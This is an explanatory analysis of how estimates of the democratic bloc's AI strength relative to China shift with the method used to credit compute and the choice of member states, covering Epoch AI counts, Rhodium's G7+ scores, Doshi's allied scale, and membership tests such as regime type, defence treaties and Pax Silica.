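# How comparisons of democratic-bloc and Chinese AI strength depend on which states are counted

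## What does a comparison of a democratic bloc with China measure?

Comparisons of national AI strength estimate how much each country, or group of countries, has of the resources that advanced AI requires. Most compare the United States with China, the two countries with by far the largest AI industries. Others add the resources of America's partners to the American total, because these states are democracies or allies, and compare the sum with China's. A *bloc* is a group of states whose resources an author adds together. There is no official list of the democratic bloc in AI, so each author draws up their own. The published lists differ over Taiwan, India, the European Union, the Gulf states, Singapore and Israel. Authors also disagree about whether Russia or any other state should be counted with China.

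Almost everything in these totals is an input, something a country needs in order to build and run AI, as opposed to what it then does with AI. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, named finances, semiconductors and models as areas of intense competition with China. The fuller list that comparisons draw on has seven entries:

- Compute, the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. Training a model takes chip time and so does every answer the model gives afterwards, so a country short of compute trains less and serves fewer users.
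- Chip production, which supplies the compute of the coming years.
- Electricity. The largest data centres draw a gigawatt or more, and chips without power do nothing.
- Research, usually counted in papers, often only the most cited ones. New methods get more out of the same chips.
- People, meaning the researchers and engineers who can do the work. They are the only input that can emigrate.
- Capital, which pays for the rest.
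- Models. Strictly speaking these are a product, but other companies build on them, and comparisons commonly include them as the number of months by which one side trails the other.

### Whose chips are they?

Compute has some of the best data of the seven, but it is also the hardest to assign to a country, because a chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by customers in a third.

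Suppose a US cloud company builds a data centre in Malaysia, fills it with 100,000 chips and rents all of it to companies in India. The chips are Malaysian if a comparison counts *located* compute, American if it counts *owned* compute and Indian if it counts *used* compute. The democratic bloc therefore gains all 100,000 chips by ownership, but it gains them by location only if Malaysia is a member, and by use only if India is. If the customers were Chinese instead, the same chips would count for the bloc by ownership and for China by use. For example, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips that they accessed remotely in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

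A government can have legal authority over a data centre because of where it is or who owns it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, describes both kinds of authority. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, it has authority over its own companies abroad, which could keep records of who uses a data centre, check what AI companies say about their use of compute, or enforce rules there. In the Malaysian example, the Malaysian and US governments therefore each have only partial authority.

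The gap between territory and ownership also appears outside data centres. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which ones each country's companies occupy and which are located on its territory. Swiss companies occupy nine elements, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies occupy one, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov add that neither ownership nor location is enough to show that the government controls the activity. That caution applies to every bloc total, since adding a state's resources to a bloc assumes that the state could and would make them available to the bloc.

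Used compute comes closest to what most readers of these comparisons want to know, which is who gets AI out of the chips. It is also the hardest to count. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes the most widely cited figures on compute, says that its ownership data tracks "ownership, not usage", and that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they work on. When OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, Epoch AI credits them to Microsoft. Much of the renting is between American companies, so it does not change the national total. For example, Epoch AI's catalogue lists a large site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle would lease, Microsoft would lease from Oracle, and OpenAI would rent from Microsoft, all of them American companies. The three ways of counting give different national totals only where a lease crosses a border.

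### The United States and China on their own

Within a year and a half Epoch AI published three counts of the two countries' compute, each on a different basis.

The oldest figures, from May 2025, are based on a catalogue of known clusters, which are large groups of linked AI chips. They place about three-quarters of the clusters' combined performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that presented the data, gives the same shares and warns that a machine's location does not determine who uses it. These figures are now out of date but still circulate.

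Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) counted compute by owner. It attributed just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to Chinese companies and over 70 percent to five American ones (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). The newest count, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), uses customs records. It places 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

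| Epoch AI's count | Credits the chips to | US share | China's share | US as a multiple of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, May 2025 | the country where they stand | about 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Owners, end of 2025 | the company that bought them | over 70% (five companies only) | just over 5% | about 14 |
| Customs records, since 2022 | the country where they ended up | 72% | about 10% | 7 |

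The American share hardly changes. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) made a separate count by location, measuring electrical capacity instead of chips, and found a slightly lower American share. Of the 13.8 gigawatts of AI data centres that it identified worldwide in 2024, 9.2 gigawatts, or 67 percent, were in the United States. China's share, however, is three times as large in Epoch AI's highest figure as in its lowest.

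Smuggled chips can explain most of the gap between the ownership count of 5 percent and the customs figure of 10 percent. Epoch AI based the ownership count on chip makers' sales figures, which do not show chips smuggled into China. The count also excludes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, but this does not explain the gap, because the customs figure counts chips by location and excludes it too. A separate Epoch AI estimate puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of all China's compute through 2025. If the other two-thirds make up the 5 percent, the total is about 8 percent. That is already close to 10 percent, and the smuggling estimate has a wide range around it.

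Customs records may reveal smuggled chips, since a server shipped from the factory to one country may appear in another's import statistics. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Sales data would count the servers missing from Malaysia's export records as still being in Malaysia.

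The 15 percent figure is harder to explain. It is a share of *known* clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little. Missing Chinese sites would make the figure too low, yet it is the highest of the three. This is probably because the catalogue also has gaps on the American side, which inflate China's share if they are large, and because the count is older and China's share has been falling. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, using the customs estimate, that 78 percent of the compute countries acquired in the first half of 2026 went to the United States, compared with 72 percent for the whole period since 2022.

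China's share also depends on whether a comparison counts chips or computing power. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, 何 reports, but about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. To compare computing power, Epoch AI converts every chip into *H100-equivalents*, units of one Nvidia H100. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses rated performance. Much of China's total now depends on Huawei's ratings, which Epoch AI cautions may not match the chips' actual performance.

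The American lead in compute is fivefold, sevenfold or fourteenfold, depending on the measure, before any allies are counted. The fourteenfold figure, which measures ownership, is on the low side because it includes only the five largest American owners. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, which agrees with the customs count. An author who measured ownership instead could report twice that lead from the same facts.

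The United States also leads alone in capital and models. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over 53 billion dollars in AI across three years with the roughly 80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. Epoch AI puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. The lead in models is much smaller. Wang puts it at six to nine months, and Brookings at several months or more. Talent is harder to compare. Wang argues that American salaries and compute draw researchers from China. Whether those researchers count toward China or the United States depends on whether an author counts talent by citizenship or by place of work.

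China generates far more electricity than the United States and publishes more of the most cited papers in AI.

### Where the list of allies can matter

The choice of member states changes the size of the democratic bloc's lead over China in located compute, but not which side leads. In the customs figures, the United States has 72 percent, China has 10, and all other countries together have 18. If that 18 percent all goes to the bloc, the bloc leads by 90 to 10. Even under the absurd assumption that it all goes to China's side, including Japan's and Britain's chips, the United States leads by 72 to 28. The *margin*, the bloc's total minus the total of China's side, therefore ranges from 44 to 80 percentage points. The same side also leads on the other two counts, where China and the rest of the world together have less than 30 percent.

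Even for the size of the lead, the choice between crediting chips by location and by ownership matters more than the choice of member states. Adding the rest of the world to the American side raises the ratio from about 7 to 1 to 9 to 1. Crediting chips to their owners' countries instead of where they are located, with no allies included, raises it to 14 to 1. A reader comparing two estimates of the democratic lead in compute that differ by a factor of two should check first how the chips were credited, then which states were counted.

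In electricity and research, by contrast, the United States alone trails China, but the United States with enough partners leads. As partners are added, including one more country eventually reverses the result. Two authors can therefore use the same statistics, make no arithmetical mistakes, and still publish opposite findings because they counted different countries.

The United States leads China in chip production on its own, as it does in compute, if chips are credited to the companies that design and sell them. On that basis, an estimate cited by the Hudson Institute puts "U.S. production" in 2026 at about 6.89 million chips, counted in units of Nvidia's B300, against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei. But nearly all advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, are packaged in Taiwan. If chips are credited to the places that make them, most of the U.S. total moves to Taiwan, which some lists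 of the bloc include and others leave out. Unlike electricity, chip production also can't simply be added up across members. A finished AI chip needs a logic die, stacks of special memory and the packaging that joins them, so a bloc that lacks any one of these can't make chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* points out that chip counts alone do not show which of them is in short supply.

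This dependence also means that the comfortable result for compute holds only for a limited time. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grows at that pace, about 60 percent of the compute that will exist a year from now will come from chips that have not yet left the factory. Changing the list of allies would not affect the American lead in chips already installed, but keeping that lead for another year requires new chips, most of which the United States cannot make at home.

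## Which states do published comparisons count?

Two of the fullest lists of the democratic bloc contain 37 states each and share 35 of them: the United States, the 27 members of the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and Mexico. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, adds Norway and Israel. *Balancing a Bigger China*, by Rush Doshi, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, adds India and New Zealand instead. Including India makes Doshi's bloc far more populous, since India has more people than all 37 states on Rhodium's list combined.

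Other publications are less specific about which countries they count, or don't add the countries up. *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, generally counts US treaty allies. It also quotes the 2025 US National Security Strategy, which gives a combined economic total for America's "treaty allies and partners". The consulting firm BCG (2026) scores countries individually. An older study, *Summary of Quad AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers the Quad, a forum of the United States, Australia, India and Japan.

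| Assessment | Members besides the US | Disputed states left out | Compared with | Measure | Headline result | Reason for the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goujon and colleagues, August 2026 | Canada, Britain, Japan, all the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico, Israel | India, Singapore, Gulf states | China alone | Mainly market shares in eight layers of technology, scored 0 to 4 | Bloc ahead in four layers, China in three, one tie | Strong incentives to align with the US on supply chains |
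| Phillips-Robins and colleagues, June 2026 | "Generally" treaty allies; India added for electricity | On a strict reading, all except the EU | China alone | Electricity, manufacturing, researchers, capital, chip companies | The coalition can outcompete the rest of the world | The US cannot build enough alone, and democracies should host AI |
| Doshi | Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the EU | Singapore, Gulf states, Israel | China alone | GDP, manufacturing, defence spending, patents, research | More than twice China's GDP at purchasing power | Only pooled capacity matches China's size |
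| National Security Strategy, 2025 | "Treaty allies and partners" | Not specified in the quoted passage | The world economy | GDP | $65 trillion, over half the world economy | Allies add economic power |
| BCG, 2026 | No bloc; EU, Japan, UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea and Britain discussed separately | No bloc | China alone | 19 indicators of AI supply | US first, EU strongest of the "middle powers" | Countries follow different strategies |
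| CSET, 2022 | Australia, India, Japan | Taiwan, the EU, Singapore, Gulf states, Israel | The EU and Southeast Asia | AI papers and investment | More papers than the EU and Southeast Asia combined | An existing forum with democratic aims |

None of these comparisons adds Russia or any other partner to China's total, though Rhodium's and Doshi's each add 36 states to the American side.

### Rhodium's G7+

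Rhodium's "G7+" bloc includes the G7, the whole EU and six other states. Only three G7 countries are EU members. Goujon and colleagues concede that the bloc's members differ in their stance toward China, but group them because each has strong geopolitical and economic incentives to align with the United States on secure supply chains and on bringing production home. A state can meet this criterion without having a defence treaty or having cooperated on anything yet.

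India might also qualify for the G7+ list. The online edition, Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, places India with Southeast Asia among the contested "rest of world" markets, but adds that India is increasingly aligning itself with suppliers outside China. An appendix on geopolitical alignment suggests that India's membership in BRICS, the group that includes China and Russia, counts against it. On politics and security, India gains 3 points for belonging to the Quad and loses 3 for belonging to BRICS, for a total of 0, while Australia receives 3.5. The same scale gives 2.5 points for a traditional free-trade agreement with the United States, which is probably Mexico's strongest qualification, so India would outscore Mexico if only American ties counted. But Rhodium uses the scale to judge which countries Washington could win over, not to decide which countries belong on the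 G7+ list.

To compare the G7+ with China, Goujon and colleagues divide the technology behind AI into eight layers, from raw materials to finished applications. For each product, they find each side's share of world supply. They go by place of manufacture where they can, and by company headquarters where they lack production data. They then convert the share to a score between 0 and 4, in effect multiplying it by four. The G7+ makes 100 percent of the world's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so it scores 4.0 for them. It makes 51 percent of older types of chip and scores 2.0.

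The scores are then averaged twice, first across products and then across groups of products. The semiconductor layer has five groups, in which the G7+ scores 3.5 (manufacturing equipment), 3.7 (materials), 2.0 (older chips), 3.6 (leading-edge chips) and 3.1 (memory), for an average of 3.2. For a few layers, the score also reflects the size of the home market or the quality of the technology.

| Layer | US | Other G7+ | G7+ total | China | Rhodium's verdict |
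|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 | China dominant |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | China leads |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 | G7+ dominant |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | G7+ dominant |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Parity |
| Connectivity (mobile networks, cables) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 | G7+ slight edge |
| Connected devices (phones, robots, drones) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 | China dominant |
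| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 | G7+ dominant |

The table scores the United States and its partners separately, so readers can compare the United States alone with China. It leads China in three layers and trails in five. One of the three leads, in semiconductors, is only 0.7 to 0.6. Adding the partners turns that narrow lead into dominance, a clear deficit in connectivity into a lead, and a small deficit in models into a tie.

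The partners add nothing to the bloc's cloud infrastructure score, because Rhodium credits data centres to the home country of the company that runs them rather than the country that hosts them. The American and Chinese scores already add up to 4, which represents the whole market, so adding another member could not raise the bloc's total.

### How the scores hide or exaggerate a change of members

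Averaging can make the loss of an important member look minor. Suppose the bloc lost all its leading-edge chip production, which AI depends on and Taiwan dominates. Its score for that group would fall from 3.6 to 0, but because the group is one of five, its semiconductor score would fall only from 3.2 to about 2.5. The bloc would still appear far ahead of China, which scores 0.6, even though it could no longer make advanced AI chips. Averaging lets strength in materials or older chips offset the lost production, although neither can replace it.

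Rhodium summarises its continuous scores in a few phrases, but its method sets no thresholds for when each phrase applies. It says China "leads" in energy, where the gap is 0.3 points, but gives the G7+ only a "slight edge" in connectivity, where the gap is 0.6. The energy gap corresponds to about 8 percent of world supply. States on neither side, including India, the Gulf states and Southeast Asian states, account for the remaining 1.1 points in energy. If the G7+ added states holding just over a quarter of those points, the energy verdict would change to a tie.

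The energy result depends even more on which chips China is assumed to use. Goujon and colleagues estimate that in 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres running American equipment. But Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so with Chinese chips that electricity would support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts would with American ones. The published score appears to use the unadjusted figure. If so, the G7+ score of 1.3 corresponds to roughly 230 gigawatts, and the bloc would have twice China's adjusted supply without adding any members.

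Adding countries to a bloc raises its score less for AI models. Rhodium bases this score on a test of capability and on each side's share of downloads of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A new member's downloads add to the bloc's share, but its models don't improve the bloc's capability if they are weaker than the best model the bloc already has. The two sides' scores for models therefore add up to 5.4, which would be impossible if both were shares of one market.

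### Treaty allies, and sometimes India

Phillips-Robins and colleagues write of democracies and the "free world", but their chart of allied strength uses a military definition. In a note beneath it, they explain that allies are "generally" US treaty allies and that the exact countries and method depend on the dataset. The chart combines six datasets, on electricity, manufacturing, AI researchers, sovereign wealth, semiconductor companies and stock markets, so each bar could count a different set of countries.

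The uncertainty matters most for Taiwan. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980, so a strict count would exclude TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, from the allied total for semiconductor companies. Yet the authors list Taiwan's chip factories among the strengths of "the United States and its partners". The EU does not quite fit the definition either, because its members Austria and Ireland have no defence treaty with the United States.

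For electricity, the paper names the major allies: Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Britain. It then adds India, described as a democracy with a massive energy buildout, and finds that the coalition pulls well ahead of China. India is not a treaty ally, so adding it changes the rule for membership. The paper does not count the Gulf states as part of the democratic coalition, although it recommends that Washington work with them without relying on them too much. It also includes a financial model of data centres in ten countries, including India and the United Arab Emirates, but the model compares places to invest and produces no bloc total.

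A small state can matter a lot on one measure. Norway is a treaty ally and a member of the G7+, and its pension fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Doshi's list omits Norway, so a comparison of sovereign wealth based on that list would leave out one of the world's largest funds.

### Allied scale, at two exchange rates

Doshi and Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state, call the pooling of economic, technological and military capacity among partners "allied scale". They set out the idea in the essay "Underestimating China", which Doshi discussed in an interview with ChinaTalk. The essay starts from the premise that, among industrial powers of similar productivity, the larger ones tend to win over time. Doshi compares the United States today with Britain around 1900, after Britain's share of world manufacturing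 had halved in 40 years.

With Doshi's ten partners, counting the EU as one, the coalition has more than twice China's GDP at purchasing power parity and about half of global manufacturing, compared with China's one third. It also spends more than twice as much as China on defence and produces more patents and top-cited research. These are measures of general economic strength, and only patents and research come close to the AI inputs that Rhodium and BCG compare.

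An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) gives the same ratios for GDP and manufacturing but uses a looser list, which has "Europe" instead of the EU, does not mention New Zealand, and ends with "and others". Readers cannot tell from the ratios which states were counted, because "more than twice" could be true for several lists.

*To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale* (2026), from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that Doshi gave a larger figure in a 2026 speech, three times China's nominal GDP. Nominal GDP converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. Purchasing-power figures adjust for local prices, which raises the totals of countries where goods and labour are cheap. This adjustment raises China's and India's totals relative to America's, but most of the other partners are rich countries with high prices,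 so the coalition's lead shrinks. The change of measure probably explains most of the difference between the two figures, although the account of the speech doesn't list the coalition's members, which may also have changed.

Nominal GDP is a better measure of what a bloc can buy on world markets, such as Nvidia chips priced in dollars, while purchasing-power GDP is a better measure of what it can do at home, where it pays engineers and builds power stations at local prices. An author can show a larger allied lead by using nominal GDP, or stress China's size by using purchasing-power GDP, without changing which states are counted.

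The choice of partners matters much more in these GDP and manufacturing totals than in compute. Doshi puts China's economy at 25 to 30 percent larger than America's at purchasing power parity, which makes the American economy about 0.8 times the size of China's. If the coalition has more than twice China's GDP, the partners must supply at least 1.2 times China's GDP, or about 60 percent of the coalition's total. In manufacturing, China makes a third of the world's output and twice as much as the United States. America therefore makes about a sixth and its partners another third, so the partners supply about two-thirds of the coalition's output. In located compute, the United States would hold most of the bloc's total even if every country except China joined. Its share would be 80 percent on Epoch AI's customs count (72 of the 90 percent outside China) and nearly 90 percent on Epoch's older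 count of known clusters.

More than half of the National Security Strategy's total also comes from allies and partners. In the passage that Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote, they add $35 trillion in economic power to America's own $30 trillion, and the United States and these countries together have more than half the world economy. The passage doesn't list the countries, and "treaty allies and partners" could include some that aren't treaty allies, such as India, Taiwan or the Gulf states.

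### Assessments that do not total a bloc against China

BCG has the data to calculate several allied totals but publishes none. Its 19 indicators cover capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. For most of them, the country with the highest value scores 1 and the others score in proportion. BCG then averages the indicators within each category. Some of the underlying amounts, such as data centre capacity, can easily be added across countries. At the end of 2025 the United States had more than 50 gigawatts, the EU 12 and China 31, so the United States and the EU together had about twice China's capacity. These figures include data centres that run no AI, which is why the American lead is much smaller than in counts of AI chips. Other indicators, such as the price of electricity or the wait for a grid connection, have no meaningful total, since a short wait in France,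 for example, doesn't help a data centre waiting in Virginia.

BCG's description of the middle powers also gives reasons not to add them to the American side. India works with the United States on infrastructure, with the EU on governance and with the UAE on compute, and engages with China to a lesser degree through BRICS. Japan uses its capital to gain influence inside the American industry, with more than $60 billion of SoftBank money in OpenAI. The EU wants computing capacity that does not depend on American cloud companies, and BCG thinks the EU could attract other countries that want an alternative to both superpowers. If that happened, the American total in Rhodium's and Doshi's comparisons would include the resources of a group formed partly to reduce dependence on the United States.

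In 2022 CSET studied the four Quad countries because their governments had committed to cooperating on technology to counter China's "techno-authoritarian model". It treated the EU as outside the bloc and compared the Quad's output of AI papers with that of the EU and Southeast Asia. Other research comparisons also use small groups. For example, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) publishes totals for AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States.

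The Quad study remains useful because it measured whether the members worked together. Its publication data covered 2010 to 2020, as its researchers explained in an article for CFR (2022). Of India's internationally co-authored AI papers, 22 percent had American co-authors, compared with 19 percent for Australia and Japan. The rates among Australia, India and Japan were below 4 percent. All three had stronger research and investment ties with China than with one another, and the United States wrote more papers with China than with its three Quad partners combined. CSET's *Quad AI*, the full report, therefore treated stronger ties among the partners as a condition of the group's success. Adding up the four countries' papers would have shown a large research bloc, but not how much its members collaborated with China.

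### Who justifies a list, and who tries another?

Goujon and colleagues give the most explicit reason for the states they include. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue at length that the United States needs a coalition, citing strained grids and local opposition to data centres, but they define its members in a note to a chart. Doshi argues for the size of the coalition but doesn't explain why it includes Mexico but not Norway or Singapore. All three recommend building the coalition whose strength they measure.

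Doshi is also the most candid about what such a total means, calling the coalition's advantage "entirely theoretical" in a speech reported by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. One principle in the speech is to assemble different groups of countries for different problems. That would be a reason to publish several lists, each with its own total, but the headline ratios come from a single coalition.

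Few published comparisons test how their results change with a different list of states. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give electricity figures with and without India. Rhodium scores the United States separately, so readers can compare it alone with China, but they can't exclude a particular partner because the table combines the other 36 states in a single column.

Rhodium keeps the list of members fixed and varies how well they cooperate. Goujon and colleagues describe two scenarios for 2035 and score the same eight layers in each. In "Winning", the members pool their markets and production, and the G7+ leads in six layers. In "Game Over", they act separately and it leads in three. The scores are assumptions the authors chose to illustrate each scenario, so they show what Rhodium believes is at stake and cannot serve as a forecast.

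The second scenario also makes it less clear which states belong to the bloc. By 2035 the United States has left Japan, South Korea and Taiwan largely to fend for themselves, and China has pressed its neighbours to accept a Chinese sphere of influence. Rhodium still credits the G7+ with 75 percent of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips, a share it could hardly reach without Taiwan.

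## What rules decide who belongs to the bloc?

A *membership rule* is the test that decides whether a state is in the bloc. At least five are possible: what kind of government the state has, whether it has a defence treaty with the United States, whether it has signed a particular declaration, how freely the United States lets it buy AI chips, and whether it makes something the others need. Each rule produces a different bloc, and the strictest version of the government rule excludes the United States.

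### Regime type

The obvious rule for a bloc described as democratic is to count democracies, but deciding which states qualify is harder. A widely used classification comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which collects ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts states into four classes as of the end of 2025. As Our World in Data (2026) summarises the scheme, citizens of an electoral democracy can take part in meaningful, free and fair multi-party elections. A liberal democracy also has individual and minority rights, equality before the law, and a legislature and courts that constrain the executive. Electoral autocracies hold elections that fall short of the democratic standard, and closed autocracies do not let citizens choose their leaders in multi-party elections.

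Freedom House, an American organisation, instead rates political rights and civil liberties, as the Pew Research Center explains. Freedom House labels each country Free, Partly Free or Not Free, and the table gives its labels from the 2025 edition, which covers 2024.

| State | V-Dem class, end of 2025 | Freedom House, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Free |
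| Taiwan | Liberal democracy | Free |
| Israel | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Free |
| India | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free |
| UAE, Qatar, Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | Not Free |

A bloc limited to liberal democracies would exclude the United States, which lost that status in 2025 for the first time in over 50 years. V-Dem also classes Canada, Britain and nine EU members, including Poland and Portugal, as electoral rather than liberal democracies, so they would be excluded too. Of the 37 states on Rhodium's G7+ list, 22 would remain. By Epoch AI's customs count, the bloc would have at most 18 percent of the world's located compute.

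A rule that admits every state that *might* be a liberal democracy, given V-Dem's margins of error, keeps the United States, Canada, Britain and Israel in the bloc. Nord and colleagues mark the states whose ratings are close enough to a boundary that they might belong in the next class, and all four have a mark for the class above. India, Singapore and Hungary have no such mark, so they count as autocracies even after allowing for error.

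The American rating may change. Nord and colleagues find that Congress's checks on the president lost a third of their value on V-Dem's scale in 2025. The election ratings stayed the same, but only because V-Dem rescores them in election years. If the 2026 midterms lower those ratings too, the United States "will fall even further", says Staffan Lindberg in a statement from the V-Dem Institute (2026). Our World in Data expects the next update in March 2027. An author who uses this rule may have to revise the bloc's membership every spring, even if no chips have moved between countries.

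A looser rule admits any democracy, liberal or electoral. The United States passes, but Rhodium's list would lose Hungary and Mexico, and Doshi's would lose those two and India. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add India to their electricity total because it is a democracy, which contradicts V-Dem's classification.

An article in the Indian magazine Open, *Assembly Elections 2026* (2026), also calls V-Dem's label for India a mischaracterisation and objects to sorting countries into watertight categories. Nord and colleagues at V-Dem concede that a typology can misclassify states near a boundary, and they put the number of democracies between 74 and 95, with 87 as the best estimate. However, they do not list India as a borderline case. The Economist Intelligence Unit's 2024 index, by contrast, classed India as a "flawed democracy", along with the United States, Singapore and Hungary. An author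 who switches to this index to admit India therefore has to admit Singapore and Hungary as well, or draw a finer line by score.

A rule that counts every democracy also admits many states that people don't usually mean by the democratic bloc. V-Dem's 87 democracies include Brazil, South Africa, Nepal and Malaysia, which barely qualifies and through which smuggled servers seem to have reached China. Being a democracy doesn't show which side a state is on, so in practice authors combine this rule with some test of alignment.

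### Defence treaties

The most familiar test of alignment is whether a state and the United States have promised to defend each other. This test needs no expert ratings, and its results seldom change. It mainly includes the other 31 NATO states, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and Thailand. New Zealand only partly qualifies, because the United States suspended its obligations to it in 1986 after a dispute over nuclear ships. Taken literally, the test also includes Brazil and much of Latin America, which a 1947 pact covers, but none of the published lists includes Brazil.

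Apart from most of the EU, every disputed state fails:

- **Taiwan** has had no treaty since 1980. American law provides for selling it defensive weapons but leaves open whether the United States would fight.
- **India** and the **UAE** are "major defence partners", a label that eases military cooperation and promises no defence.
- **Singapore** lets American ships and aircraft use its bases, also without a mutual defence treaty.
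- **Israel** receives billions of dollars a year in military aid and is a "major non-NATO ally", which despite the name is not a treaty alliance.
- **Qatar** has an executive order from October 2025, in which President Trump undertook to treat an attack on it as a threat to American security. A later president can cancel an order.
- **Saudi Arabia** signed a defence agreement with Washington in November 2025, but not a mutual defence treaty that the US Senate had approved.

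A rule that counted all treaty allies and no other states would keep 30 of Rhodium's 37 states. It would drop Taiwan, Israel, Mexico and the four EU members outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta). It would add Turkey, the Philippines and Thailand, all of which V-Dem classifies as electoral autocracies. The bloc would then include Turkey's resources but not Taiwan's chip factories. Few people comparing AI strength would want that, which is presumably why Phillips-Robins and colleagues say only that they "generally" count treaty allies.

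Saudi Arabia shows why the rule has to specify a treaty with the United States. In August 2026 it signed a joint defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan in Mecca. If allies of US allies counted, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan would both belong to the bloc because Turkey is a NATO member. New Lines Magazine's *Fearing Iran, Saudi Arabia Looks To Draw Turkey and Nuclear-Armed Pakistan Closer* (2026) describes the agreement as serious for the coming months but unlikely to become a lasting alliance like NATO. Chatham House's *Should Egypt join the Mecca Pact?* (2026) predicts that Iran and its proxies will test it soon.

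Even where alliance membership clearly places a state in the bloc, the commitment it brings is military. NATO membership obliges Turkey to help when another member is attacked, but not to host American data centres or keep chips away from China.

### Signed declarations

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven states signed its non-binding founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026 and India in February. As of February, the EU, Canada and Taiwan had taken part without signing.

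Lists from those months are now badly out of date. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Adding up the individual accessions through the end of July gives 26 states plus the EU:

- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea
- **Europe:** Britain, Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden, and the EU as a body
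- **Middle East:** Israel, Qatar, the UAE
- **Americas:** the United States, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay

The small gap between the two counts may come from Italy, which signed only on 31 July.

Sources disagree on whether the Netherlands is a member of Pax Silica. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* names it among the states that formed the alliance, and The New Arab's *What is Pax Silica and why Qatar, UAE joined the US-led alliance* (2026) lists it as a member in January, citing the State Department. But the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) does not include it among the seven signatories. Elcano's list also includes the UAE, which had not signed in December either, so the list appears to show participants rather than signatories. The Dutch technology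 publication Bits&Chips says the Netherlands was the only EU member to "participate".

The Netherlands took part in Pax Silica from the start but became a signatory half a year later, in June 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026), which announced the signature, is dated 24 June. Its text mentions 23 July, but that must be a slip, because it describes the European Commission as still intending to sign, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reported the EU's signature on 25 June.

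The Commission signed on behalf of the EU, but only seven member states have also signed for themselves. Anyone who applies this rule has to decide whether the EU's signature counts for the other 20, including France, Spain and Poland.

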